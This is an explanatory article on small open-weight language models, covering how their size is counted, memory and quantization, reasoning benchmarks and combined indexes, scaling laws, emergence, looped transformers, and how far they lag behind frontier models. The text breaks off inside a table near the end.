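# Small open-weight language models and how their reasoning compares with the frontier

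## What is a small open-weight model, and how is its reasoning tested?

A small open-weight language model is a text-generating neural network that can run on a phone, a laptop or a single graphics card, and whose parameters (learned values) anyone can download. "Small" here means up to about 10 billion parameters in total, while the largest open-weight models have more than a trillion. Models of a few billion parameters now solve competition mathematics and programming problems that only the largest models solved a year or so earlier, which makes them a good test case for whether reasoning requires scale. Any answer depends on how one counts size and what the tests measure.

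### Tokens, parameters and training stages

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling step picks one token, and the computation runs again with that token added to the text, so a thousand-token answer takes roughly a thousand passes through the network.

Parameters are the numbers that a network multiplies and adds in each pass. They are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. A model's size is its number of parameters, written 3B for three billion, though model names round this number loosely. *MiniCPM5-2B*, for example, has 2,516,756,480 parameters. It comes from OpenBMB, a Chinese lab that Tsinghua University's language-processing group founded with the company ModelBest. Just under 2 billion of the parameters are in the model's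 42 layers of computation. The rest are in embeddings, tables that translate between tokens and lists of numbers, so the "2B" in the name is accurate only if the embeddings are left out.

Training runs in stages. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* is a useful example because the lab published the model after each of its three stages, so anyone can download all three versions and measure what the later stages added. In the first stage, the model predicts the next token across an enormous amount of text, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text competently but has no particular tendency to answer questions. The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses the same kind of prediction on worked examples of instructions and good responses. For a reasoning model, these examples include reasoning traces, which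 are the intermediate steps written out before an answer. In the last stage, OpenBMB combined reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts, with a form of distillation in which a teacher model grades the student's output token by token.

Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build the OLMo models, reserves "open source" for models released with their training data and code, such as OLMo and Hugging Face's SmolLM. By this definition, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models are only open-weight, while Claude and GPT are available only through their makers' services. Among open-weight models, Qwen and Google's Gemma 4 use the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, whereas Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires large providers of inference services to sign a separate agreement. The missing training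 data matters more than the licence for judging reasoning, because outsiders without the data cannot search directly for contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data.

### Two ways to count size

A dense model, such as MiniCPM5-2B, uses all of its parameters to produce every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into many blocks, called experts, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters, and they can be a small fraction of the total.

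OpenBMB's newest release, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, has 15B parameters in total, of which 2.77B are active, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026). It needs about as much arithmetic per token as a 3B dense model, but the machine still has to store all 15B parameters. The model therefore qualifies as small only by its active count.

Sina's hands-on article *刚刚，面壁智能开源端侧新王炸！2.5B 的速度，IMO & CMO 金牌的脑子* (2026) reports that the model produces 52 tokens a second on an iPhone 18 Pro Max with no memory limit, and 30 a second when limited to about 3 GB. The model's 15B parameters do not all fit in 3 GB, so the phone has to fetch experts as the router selects them, which slows the model down. ModelBest trained the model to predict which experts the next layer would need so that the phone could load them early. This was about 12% faster than the company's previous loading method.

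Published lists define size classes differently. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* counts total parameters and puts K2 Horizon 7B in the same class as Gemma 4 31B, a dense model more than four times its size, and Qwen3.6 35B A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 3B active parameters. Dense models of roughly 27B to 32B are better treated as a separate class, because they fit on one graphics card but on little other hardware that people own.

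### What fits on which machine

The memory sum is simple. Models usually come with 16 bits, or two bytes, for each parameter, so 3 billion parameters take 6 GB. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits, half a byte, the same model takes 1.5 GB. In general:

memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

| Total parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Where the 4-bit version fits |
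|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 6 GB | 3 GB | 1.5 GB | Phone |
| 7B | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB | Ordinary laptop |
| 15B | 30 GB | 15 GB | 7.5 GB | Graphics card with 12 GB |
| 31B | 62 GB | 31 GB | 15.5 GB | Graphics card with 24 GB |

Actual file sizes are close to this. For MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, Local Model Watch's *「MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B」15BパラメータのMoE言語モデル* (2026) lists an 8-bit file of 14.9 GB and a 3-bit file of 5.8 GB. The site adds a fifth to each size for working memory, so the 8-bit model fits on a 24 GB card and the 3-bit model on an 8 GB card. Developers design models for these limits. Google DeepMind intends the two smallest models in its *Gemma 4* family, E2B and E4B, for phones and single-board computers such as the Raspberry Pi, and the 12B, 26B and 31B models for consumer graphics cards. A laptop with 16 GB of memory can hold a 7B model at 8 bits but can hardly hold one at 16 bits, because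 the operating system also needs memory.

Storing a model's parameters in fewer bits makes them less precise, and how much this appears to change the model depends on the test. Atomic Chat, which made the quantized files that Local Model Watch describes, checked how often each version's most probable next token matched that of the 16-bit version. Agreement was 97.1% at 8 bits, 93.7% at 4 bits, 84.8% at 3 bits, and 77.3% for a build that stores about half its parameters at roughly one bit. Yet on 256 school-level mathematics and science questions, the 3-bit version got 229 right and the 4-bit version 233. The questions were easy and Atomic Chat had switched reasoning traces off, so these similar scores are only weak evidence that the two versions would perform similarly on long chains of reasoning, where changing an early token can alter everything after it.

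Working memory also grows with the length of the text, because the network stores intermediate results for each token it has processed. A user's post on MiniCPM5-2B, *Can you make a 3:1 SWA version or linear attention version?*, gives a figure of 42 KiB per token. At that rate, a reasoning trace of 30,000 tokens takes up about 1.3 GB, as much as the whole model does at 4 bits. Memory therefore limits long reasoning on a phone, as does the time a user is willing to wait.

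### The tests

Seven benchmarks supply most of the evidence on how well small models reason.

| Test | What it asks | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems needing a few steps of arithmetic | The final number |
| MATH | High-school competition problems; many evaluations use a 500-problem subset, MATH-500 | An expression equivalent to the reference answer |
| AIME | The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, 30 new problems a year | An integer of up to three digits |
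| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 olympiad-level problems chosen and reworked to have short answers | The final answer |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written to resist a web search | One choice out of four |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces | A program that passes all the tests |
| Humanity's Last Exam | About 2,500 questions by specialists, from mathematics to the humanities | A short answer or a multiple choice |

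According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a script first puts each AIME 2025 answer into standard form, and a second language model checks for equivalence as a backup, so that 3/2 and 1.5 count as the same. On Humanity's Last Exam, a language model judges every answer. Random guessing scores 25% on GPQA Diamond and almost nothing on AIME. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

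None of the seven checks the reasoning, so a flawed argument that arrives at the right integer gets full credit. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is stricter because human graders mark complete proofs, giving up to 7 points for each of six problems. Sina reports that two mathematicians gave MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B 32 of the 42 points on the 2026 problems, three above the gold-medal line. Unlike these tests, the ARC puzzles require almost no learned knowledge. The solver has to find the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids.

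Several of these tests no longer separate the best models. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) calls a benchmark "saturated" when all or most models have effectively solved it, and counts GSM8K as fully saturated. Frontier models have also saturated, or nearly saturated, MATH, AIME, LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis dropped MATH-500 from its main index in August 2025, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench in January 2026, and GPQA Diamond in September 2026. IMO-AnswerBench is probably at or near saturation too, since a model with under 3B active parameters can reach a gold-medal score on full olympiad proofs. Humanity's Last Exam has lasted longer. Artificial Analysis replaced the full set in October 2026 with HLE-Diamond, a selection of 1,000 questions that it still uses.

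A test on which frontier models score near the maximum can still distinguish between small models. Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 4 E2B scored 37.5% on AIME 2026 and 43.4% on GPQA Diamond, low enough that a better model would score clearly higher. But when a small model matches a frontier model near the maximum, their equal scores don't show how either would do on harder problems.

### One attempt or many

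Reasoning models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the same model may solve a problem on one run and fail on the next. The standard measure, pass@1, is the share of problems solved in a single attempt, and evaluators steady it by averaging over repeats. With n attempts in all, and pᵢ equal to 1 if attempt i is correct and 0 if it is wrong:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

Artificial Analysis ran each AIME 2025 question ten times for this purpose.

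Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers generally run a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that a random choice of k attempts would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 10 attempts at a problem are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The model has not changed between the two figures. Pass@5 credits it with any correct answer among the five, and a user would still need some way of recognising which one that was.

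Some headline results fit neither measure. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B earned its olympiad score through a loop in which it wrote a proof, looked for the weak step, revised it and checked again. This is a legitimate way to use a small model, but the score reflects the procedure and computing time as well as the model, so it is not directly comparable with another model's single attempt.

### Combined indexes

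Because individual tests saturate within a year or two, comparisons over longer periods need a way of joining them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which borrows from educational testing the idea of comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, and each benchmark also has a slope, a, for how sharply scores rise with capability. In simplified form, the expected score is an S-shaped curve:

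expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Fitting all the results together puts models on one scale, even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may get low values even if they are very capable in their own field. This warning applies to many small models trained mainly for mathematics.

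The Artificial Analysis Progress Index uses the same statistical idea to compare models released years apart on one scale. MiniCPM5-2B scores 221 in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*, and K2 Horizon 7B scores 263 in the list for the next size up.

The same firm's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of whichever tests the current version contains. Version 5.0.1 has nine, in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Most of the weight is on long practical tasks, such as producing business documents from thousands of source files or changing code in real software projects. Of the seven benchmarks above, only Humanity's Last Exam is represented, by HLE-Diamond, which has 10% of the weight. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B can therefore reach gold-medal level on olympiad proofs and still score 11 on the Intelligence Index.

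Scores from versions with different tests are not directly comparable. When version 4.0 arrived in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to about 50, as VentureBeat reported, although no model had got worse. By August the leader, Claude Opus 5, scored 63 on version 4.1.1. Version 5.0 introduced harder tests in October. In September, ifeng's *2B参数！国产“小钢炮”模型开源，打赢12B谷歌Gemma 4* (2026) gave MiniCPM5-2B a score of 23, when a release of version 4 was in use. Its larger sibling scored 11 in December, on version 5.0.1. The difference between these scores therefore does not show that the larger model has half the ability of the smaller one.

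Many older models also have no available score on the new scale. Sebastian Raschka, who maintains a gallery of language-model designs, found version 5.0 totals for only 15 of its 110 entries in early November 2026. The website Globaia, which had charted the best models with the Intelligence Index since 2023, switched to Epoch AI's method that month for the same reason.

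## Why would a larger model reason better?

"Scale" can refer to five different quantities, and a small language model has to be small in only one of them.

| Kind of scale | What it counts | Example: Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The learned numbers in the network | 1.7 billion |
| Training data | The tokens the network learns from | 36 trillion |
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations during training, about 6 × parameters × tokens | About 3.7 × 10²³ |
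| Answering compute | Operations while the model writes, about 2 × parameters × tokens written | About 10¹⁴ for a trace of 30,000 tokens |
| Teacher compute | Operations spent on a stronger model that the small one learns from | The cost of the larger Qwen3 models that taught it |

The figure of 36 trillion tokens comes from a comparison in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). DeepMind's Chinchilla, a 70B model from 2022, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Qwen3 1.7B has about a fortieth of Chinchilla's parameters, but its training took more than 60% as much computation. A small model can also use more computation than a large one while answering. A 3B model that writes a 30,000-token trace performs more than twice as many operations as a 70B model that answers in 500 tokens.

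Data and computation can therefore make up for some missing parameters. It is less clear how many they can make up for, or whether some part of reasoning depends on parameters alone.

### What the scaling laws predict

Training a language model means reducing its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in a text. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. An average loss of 1.93 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14.5%.

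Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted one formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts the size term by 21%, and doubling the data cuts the data term by 18%. Because the formula adds the two terms, more data can shrink the data term towards zero but has no effect on the size term. A small model's loss therefore cannot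 fall below E + A/N^a, however much text it is trained on.

With a fixed training budget, a lab must choose between a bigger network and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter, far more text than labs were then using. They tested this by giving Chinchilla the same training compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

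The rule has held up better than the constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The DeepMind team had rounded b too coarsely, and its fitting software had stopped before it found the best values, as members of the team later confirmed. The new constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla, while the old ones imply about 70.

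The correction matters for small models. Suppose a 3B model has an unlimited supply of fresh text, so that its data term is zero:

| Constants | Model | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3B, unlimited data | 0.244 | 0 | 1.93 |
| Original | Chinchilla, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Refit | 3B, unlimited data | 0.244 | 0 | 2.06 |
| Refit | Chinchilla, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

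With the original constants, the 3B model levels off at about the loss that Chinchilla reached, but only because the constants were rounded. Without rounding, Chinchilla is slightly ahead, with a loss of 1.92 against 1.94. With the refit constants, the 3B model levels off at a clearly higher loss than Chinchilla's, and a model would need about 11B parameters to match Chinchilla even with unlimited text.

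Both fits are extrapolated far beyond their data here, since none of the models behind them was trained on more than about 500 billion tokens. The formula may also be too simple. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law that combines the two terms differently. On one large collection of training runs, it predicted the losses of larger models with about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error, although it was barely better in the most distant extrapolations. Data quality matters too. Besiroglu and colleagues mention work by Bi and others in which higher-quality data favoured fewer tokens per parameter, and so a larger network for the same budget.

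### Why labs train small models for so long

Labs ignore the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter when they build small models. Qwen3 1.7B was trained on about 21,000 tokens per parameter, a thousand times that ratio. The same amount of computation could have trained a 55B model on 1.1 trillion tokens. The refitted formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for that model, compared with 2.14 for Qwen3 1.7B.

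But the 55B model would take up 110 GB at 16 bits, compared with 3.4 GB for the 1.7B model, and would need 32 times as much arithmetic for every token it wrote. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-token rule minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. It doesn't count the computation needed to use the model afterwards, which can far exceed the computation used in training if millions of people use it. The additional training text also helped the 1.7B model, since the formula predicts a loss of 2.41 at 20 tokens per parameter and the other 99.9% of the data reduced that prediction by 0.27.

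Loss is only an indirect guide to reasoning, however, because it averages over all kinds of text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but Hoffmann and colleagues report that it scored lower on college mathematics (32% against 37%) and formal logic (33% against 36%). These subjects have only a hundred or so questions each, so the differences may be due to chance. Still, random guessing scores 25%, so Chinchilla had hardly any ability in formal logic despite being clearly better than Gopher at predicting text.

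### Does reasoning appear suddenly?

In 2022, there seemed to be direct evidence that small models could not reason. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed near zero until they reached 13B parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed 68B. The benefit of written reasoning also seemed to be emergent. On GSM8K, writing out intermediate steps beat answering directly only at around 100B parameters. If that threshold were fixed, reasoning traces would not help a 3B model.

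Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jump can come from the way researchers score the test. Suppose that a solution has 20 steps, that each step is right with probability p, and that errors are independent. The whole solution is then right with probability p²⁰:

| Each step right | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
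| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A steady improvement in each step looks like a sudden leap when only a perfect solution counts. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, and the improvement with size became smooth. When they used more test questions, even the smaller models scored above zero. In BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade.

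This explains the jump, but the jump still matters, because a proof with 18 of 20 steps right is of little use to someone who needs a correct one. There is also some evidence that thresholds can remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models stayed at chance on certain tasks until their loss fell below a particular value, even when the metric was continuous. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed alike, so a small model could cross such a threshold with enough data.

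Later small models did cross the thresholds of 2022. Zhu and colleagues tested several base models on GSM8K with the same software:

| Base model | Training tokens | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 trillion | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 trillion | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18 trillion | 61% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36 trillion | 70% |

A difference of 0.7 billion parameters can hardly explain a gap of 68 points. Part of the gap probably comes from the amount of training data, and more of it from the data's content, including how much mathematics it contains and perhaps how many questions like those in GSM8K. Models of this size also solve much harder problems after further training on reasoning traces. A 1.5B model that DeepSeek distilled from its large R1 model scored 30% on AIME 2024. Its answers rely on the step-by-step writing that once seemed to need 100 billion parameters. By late 2026, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B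 had shown that under 3B active parameters were enough for gold-medal olympiad proofs.

So the model sizes at which Wei and colleagues saw long chains of reasoning start to succeed depended on the training methods of the time. Each method may still have a minimum size, but the small models show that better methods can lower it by a factor of fifty or more.

### What a network can compute in one pass

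Scaling laws describe how performance changes with model size but don't explain why. Complexity theory, which classifies computational problems by the resources needed to solve them, offers a partial explanation that has more to do with a model's depth than its number of parameters.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, all token positions simultaneously gather information from earlier positions. So a 24-layer model performs 24 rounds of computation before it produces each token, whether the problem is short or long.

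Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer of fixed depth, without written steps, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, even if the circuit may be very wide and its gates can take majority votes. Adding or multiplying two long numbers is in TC⁰, but tracking five cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps probably isn't. Where each swap leaves the cups depends on all the swaps before it. This argument assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than a neighbouring class, NC¹, which has not been proved.

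Written steps get round the restriction because each pass can build on the tokens already written. A model with 24 layers that writes 1,000 tokens performs 24,000 rounds of computation, one after another. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds as the number of steps grows with the problem's length. Steps that grow only with the logarithm of the length add little, while steps in proportion to the length are enough to follow the cups. If the number of steps may grow as any polynomial of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

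Two other groups reached similar conclusions for specific tasks. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. A fixed-depth network would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem to answer these directly, but a constant-size network can solve them by writing out the steps. Models with three layers learned the tasks almost perfectly this way. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a fixed-depth transformer can evaluate any logic circuit with T gates if it writes T steps. In their experiments, the steps helped shallow models the most.

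In this theory, a small model that is allowed to write enough steps can solve any problem that a large one can. But the theorems describe what happens as problems become arbitrarily long, and exam questions have a limited length. On a problem of moderate length, a deeper network can do more computation in each pass, so it needs to write fewer steps, each of which takes time and could contain a mistake.

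### Being able to represent a solution and being able to learn it

These proofs show that suitable parameter values exist, not that training will find them. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) gives an example in which a model must decide whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones in certain positions, without being told which positions count. A small network can easily represent the rule. Ordinary training on questions and answers does not find it in any reasonable time, because a nearly correct choice of positions predicts the answer no better than a completely wrong one, so training gets no signal that it is close. If the examples also give the running result after each relevant bit, training succeeds. For the same reason, a small model can learn from a stronger model's reasoning traces a method it might never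 have found from the final answers.

Extra parameters may also make learning easier. According to one common hypothesis, a large network starts with so many random features that some are likely to be close to useful ones, and training can strengthen those. If so, a model may need more parameters to learn a way of reasoning than to carry it out.

Such ideas are hard to test with models trained on natural text, because larger models have usually also been trained on different data. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on artificial problems, so that they control all the training data. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1*, generated school-style word problems with so many possible structures that a model could not memorise solutions. A model with 16 layers and a width of 576 (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token)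 solved longer problems than one with 4 layers and a width of 1,920, although the 4-layer model was at least twice as large.

Depth mattered even though both networks wrote out their steps, because a good solver has to work out which quantities the question depends on before writing the first step. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read this information from the network's internal states, and found that for quantities further removed from the question, the classifiers could read it only in deeper layers. Some of this planning happened before the model wrote anything, so written steps could not replace all of the depth.

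A larger model can reason worse than a smaller one. In *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Reasoning?*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built artificial knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts such as who is whose parent. They removed some facts that followed from others, trained models of various sizes on the rest, and tested whether the models could infer the missing ones. As size increased, performance first improved and then got worse, because the largest models memorised individual facts and learned less about the rules connecting them. The best size grew in proportion to a measure of the graph's complexity.

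This does not mean that frontier models are too large. Wang and colleagues trained on a small, fixed set of facts that the bigger networks could memorise completely, but nobody can build a network big enough to memorise most of the text on the web. The models also had to infer the missing facts without writing out intermediate steps. Still, the experiment suggests that storing facts and combining them place different demands on a network.

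### Looping: more depth with the same parameters

If reasoning needs depth more than parameters, a network could use the same layers several times. A looped transformer does this by feeding the output of a block of layers back into the same block before it produces a token. Four layers looped six times have the same depth as a 24-layer network and do as much arithmetic, but with a sixth of the layer parameters. The tiny recursive networks that solve ARC puzzles use a similar idea with a few million parameters.

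Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, first tried looping on artificial tasks, with no written steps:

| Task | One layer, used once | One layer, looped | Ordinary network of equal depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 32 three-digit numbers | 0% | 99.6% (12 loops) | 100% (12 layers) |
| Follow 32 links back through a string of letters | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 loops) | 99.6% (6 layers) |
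| Solve school-style arithmetic problems written in symbols | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 loops) | 73.2% (8 layers) |

On these tasks, the ordinary network's extra parameters barely helped. The looped network learned its solution through ordinary training, so the result applies to what such a network can learn as well as what it can represent.

Natural language gave a more mixed picture. Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with 1B parameters on 250 billion tokens, along with shallower models, both looped and unlooped. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

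| Tasks | 24 layers | 12 layers | 12 layers, looped twice | 4 layers | 4 layers, looped 6 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from memory | 11.2 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| Questions about a given text | 33.9 | 26.9 | 30.8 | 13.8 | 26.2 |
| Mathematical word problems | 29.3 | 26.7 | 34.3 | 9.7 | 24.8 |
| Simple reasoning | 47.5 | 35.7 | 51.2 | 19.4 | 56.9 |

The simple reasoning tasks are small puzzles such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?", which need no outside knowledge. Both looped models, even the one with four distinct layers, beat the full model on these puzzles but remained behind it on facts. They were also worse at predicting text in general, so they reasoned better than their loss would suggest. Networks with different designs may therefore reason differently even when their loss is equal.

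Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the depth, so each further loop helped less than the one before. The same paper proves that a looped model can in principle simulate T written steps with T loops. Looping can also carry more information from one step to the next, because it passes on the internal state at every position, while a written step adds only one token.

Some of the benefit may come from repetition itself. In another experiment, Saunshi and colleagues trained a full 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed successive blocks of layers to resemble one another. In the best version, accuracy on word problems rose from 29.3% to 36.4%, and the loss hardly changed. The model had as many separate parameters as before, so saving parameters cannot explain the gain. Researchers do not yet know why similar layers would help reasoning.

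### Looped language models at full training scale

These 1B models were too weak to compete with released models of their time. Zhu and colleagues applied looping at a much larger scale in Ouro, a pair of open-weight models with 1.4B and 2.6B parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Each model passes a token through all of its layers up to four times, so the smaller one, which has 24 layers, can apply as many layers of computation as a 96-layer model.

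Easy tokens do not need four passes. After each pass, a small additional component called an exit gate estimates the probability that the model should stop there. The model stops once the accumulated probability exceeds a threshold that the user can set. During training, the gate and the network minimise

Σ p(t) × ℓ(t) − β × H(p)

for each token, where p(t) is the probability of stopping after pass t, ℓ(t) is the prediction loss after that pass, and β is a constant. H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is highest when all the passes are equally likely. Without this last term, later passes would start with a slightly lower loss and get more weight. They would then receive more training and improve further, until the model always used every pass. In a second stage, the language model stays fixed and the gate learns to continue only while another pass noticeably improves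 the prediction.

Ouro's results, in percent, look very strong beside those of ordinary models two to three times its size:

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, base model | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| GSM8K, base model | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MMLU, base model | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| AIME 2025, reasoning model, pass@1 | 46.3 | 51.3 | 50.3 | 66.7 |
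| GPQA, reasoning model | 45.5 | 54.5 | 52.7 | 59.1 |

Much of Ouro's lead on MATH-500 probably comes from its training data. The last stage of its base training used 300 billion tokens with many questions and worked solutions, which would help a base model on this kind of test. The lead disappeared after all the models were trained to reason, and the 2.6B Ouro was 16 points behind Qwen3 8B on AIME 2025. It still kept up with Qwen3 4B on mathematics, though it was trained on about a fifth as many tokens as the Qwen3 models.

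Looping saves memory but not computation, since four passes through 1.4B parameters take about as much arithmetic as one pass through a 5.6B model. It also made training harder. The developers began with eight passes but reduced them to four after the loss became unstable. Reinforcement learning brought no further gain, partly because standard software for fast text generation is built for models in which every token takes the same path through the network.

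To separate knowledge from reasoning, Zhu and colleagues also ran controlled experiments with artificial facts. Looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter (about 350 MB for a 1.4B model), no matter how many times the looped models looped. But the looped models were much better at tasks that required combining several facts.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, found the same division in a much stronger model. Its *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 26.4B parameters in total, small enough to fit on one graphics card. The middle 12 of its 24 layers run three times for each token, so the model does as much arithmetic per token as one with 5.4B active parameters, although it has only 3.4B.

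Inkling 2 Mini scores 20 on the Intelligence Index, the same as the dense model Qwen3.8 27B, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026). Inkling generated 38% more tokens per task than Qwen but used about 2.8 times less computation. Much of that saving must come from Inkling's mixture-of-experts design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of looping.

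A research version with an adjustable number of loops allows a cleaner test. Thinking Machines Lab measured its time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of the tasks a model can do as the time people need for them. Without written reasoning, the horizon rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. On a test of step-by-step reasoning, performance kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as the model had used in training. Its written traces became shorter with more loops but stayed readable. The additional passes made no difference on tests of factual knowledge, including AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified.

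## How quickly have small models improved, and how far behind the frontier are they?

Small models have usually taken six months to a year to match a frontier model's score on a popular exam. On broader measures they are well over a year behind, and on long practical tasks even the best score very low. The apparent gap depends heavily on which models and tests one compares.

### How to compute a lag

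A lag is the time between a frontier model first reaching a score and a small or open-weight model reaching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the day a publicly available proprietary model first matched or exceeded an open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. For example, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, on November 4, 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1, so Kimi was 64 days behind.

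The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. By December 3, Kimi still led the open-weight models and was 93 days behind. An estimate can therefore refer to the lag at release or the lag today, which can differ a lot. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon Ergo 175 days. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lags are longer.

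Scores also have margins of error, which can change the estimated lag by months. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, a score of 151.6 on its Capabilities Index. The first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. But the error range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the bottom of that range would match it with GPT-5, released more than eight months earlier, while a score at the top would mean no lag. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, since some of the error affects all models alike, but a lag based on one pair of models is only a rough estimate.

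### What the published estimates cover

Using scores up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, an NVIDIA RTX 5090 costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. In May 2026, it calculated that the best open-weight models of any size had been four months behind the frontier on average since January.

| Estimate | Models it covers | Lag |
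|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to August 2025 | Up to about 33B, on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months |
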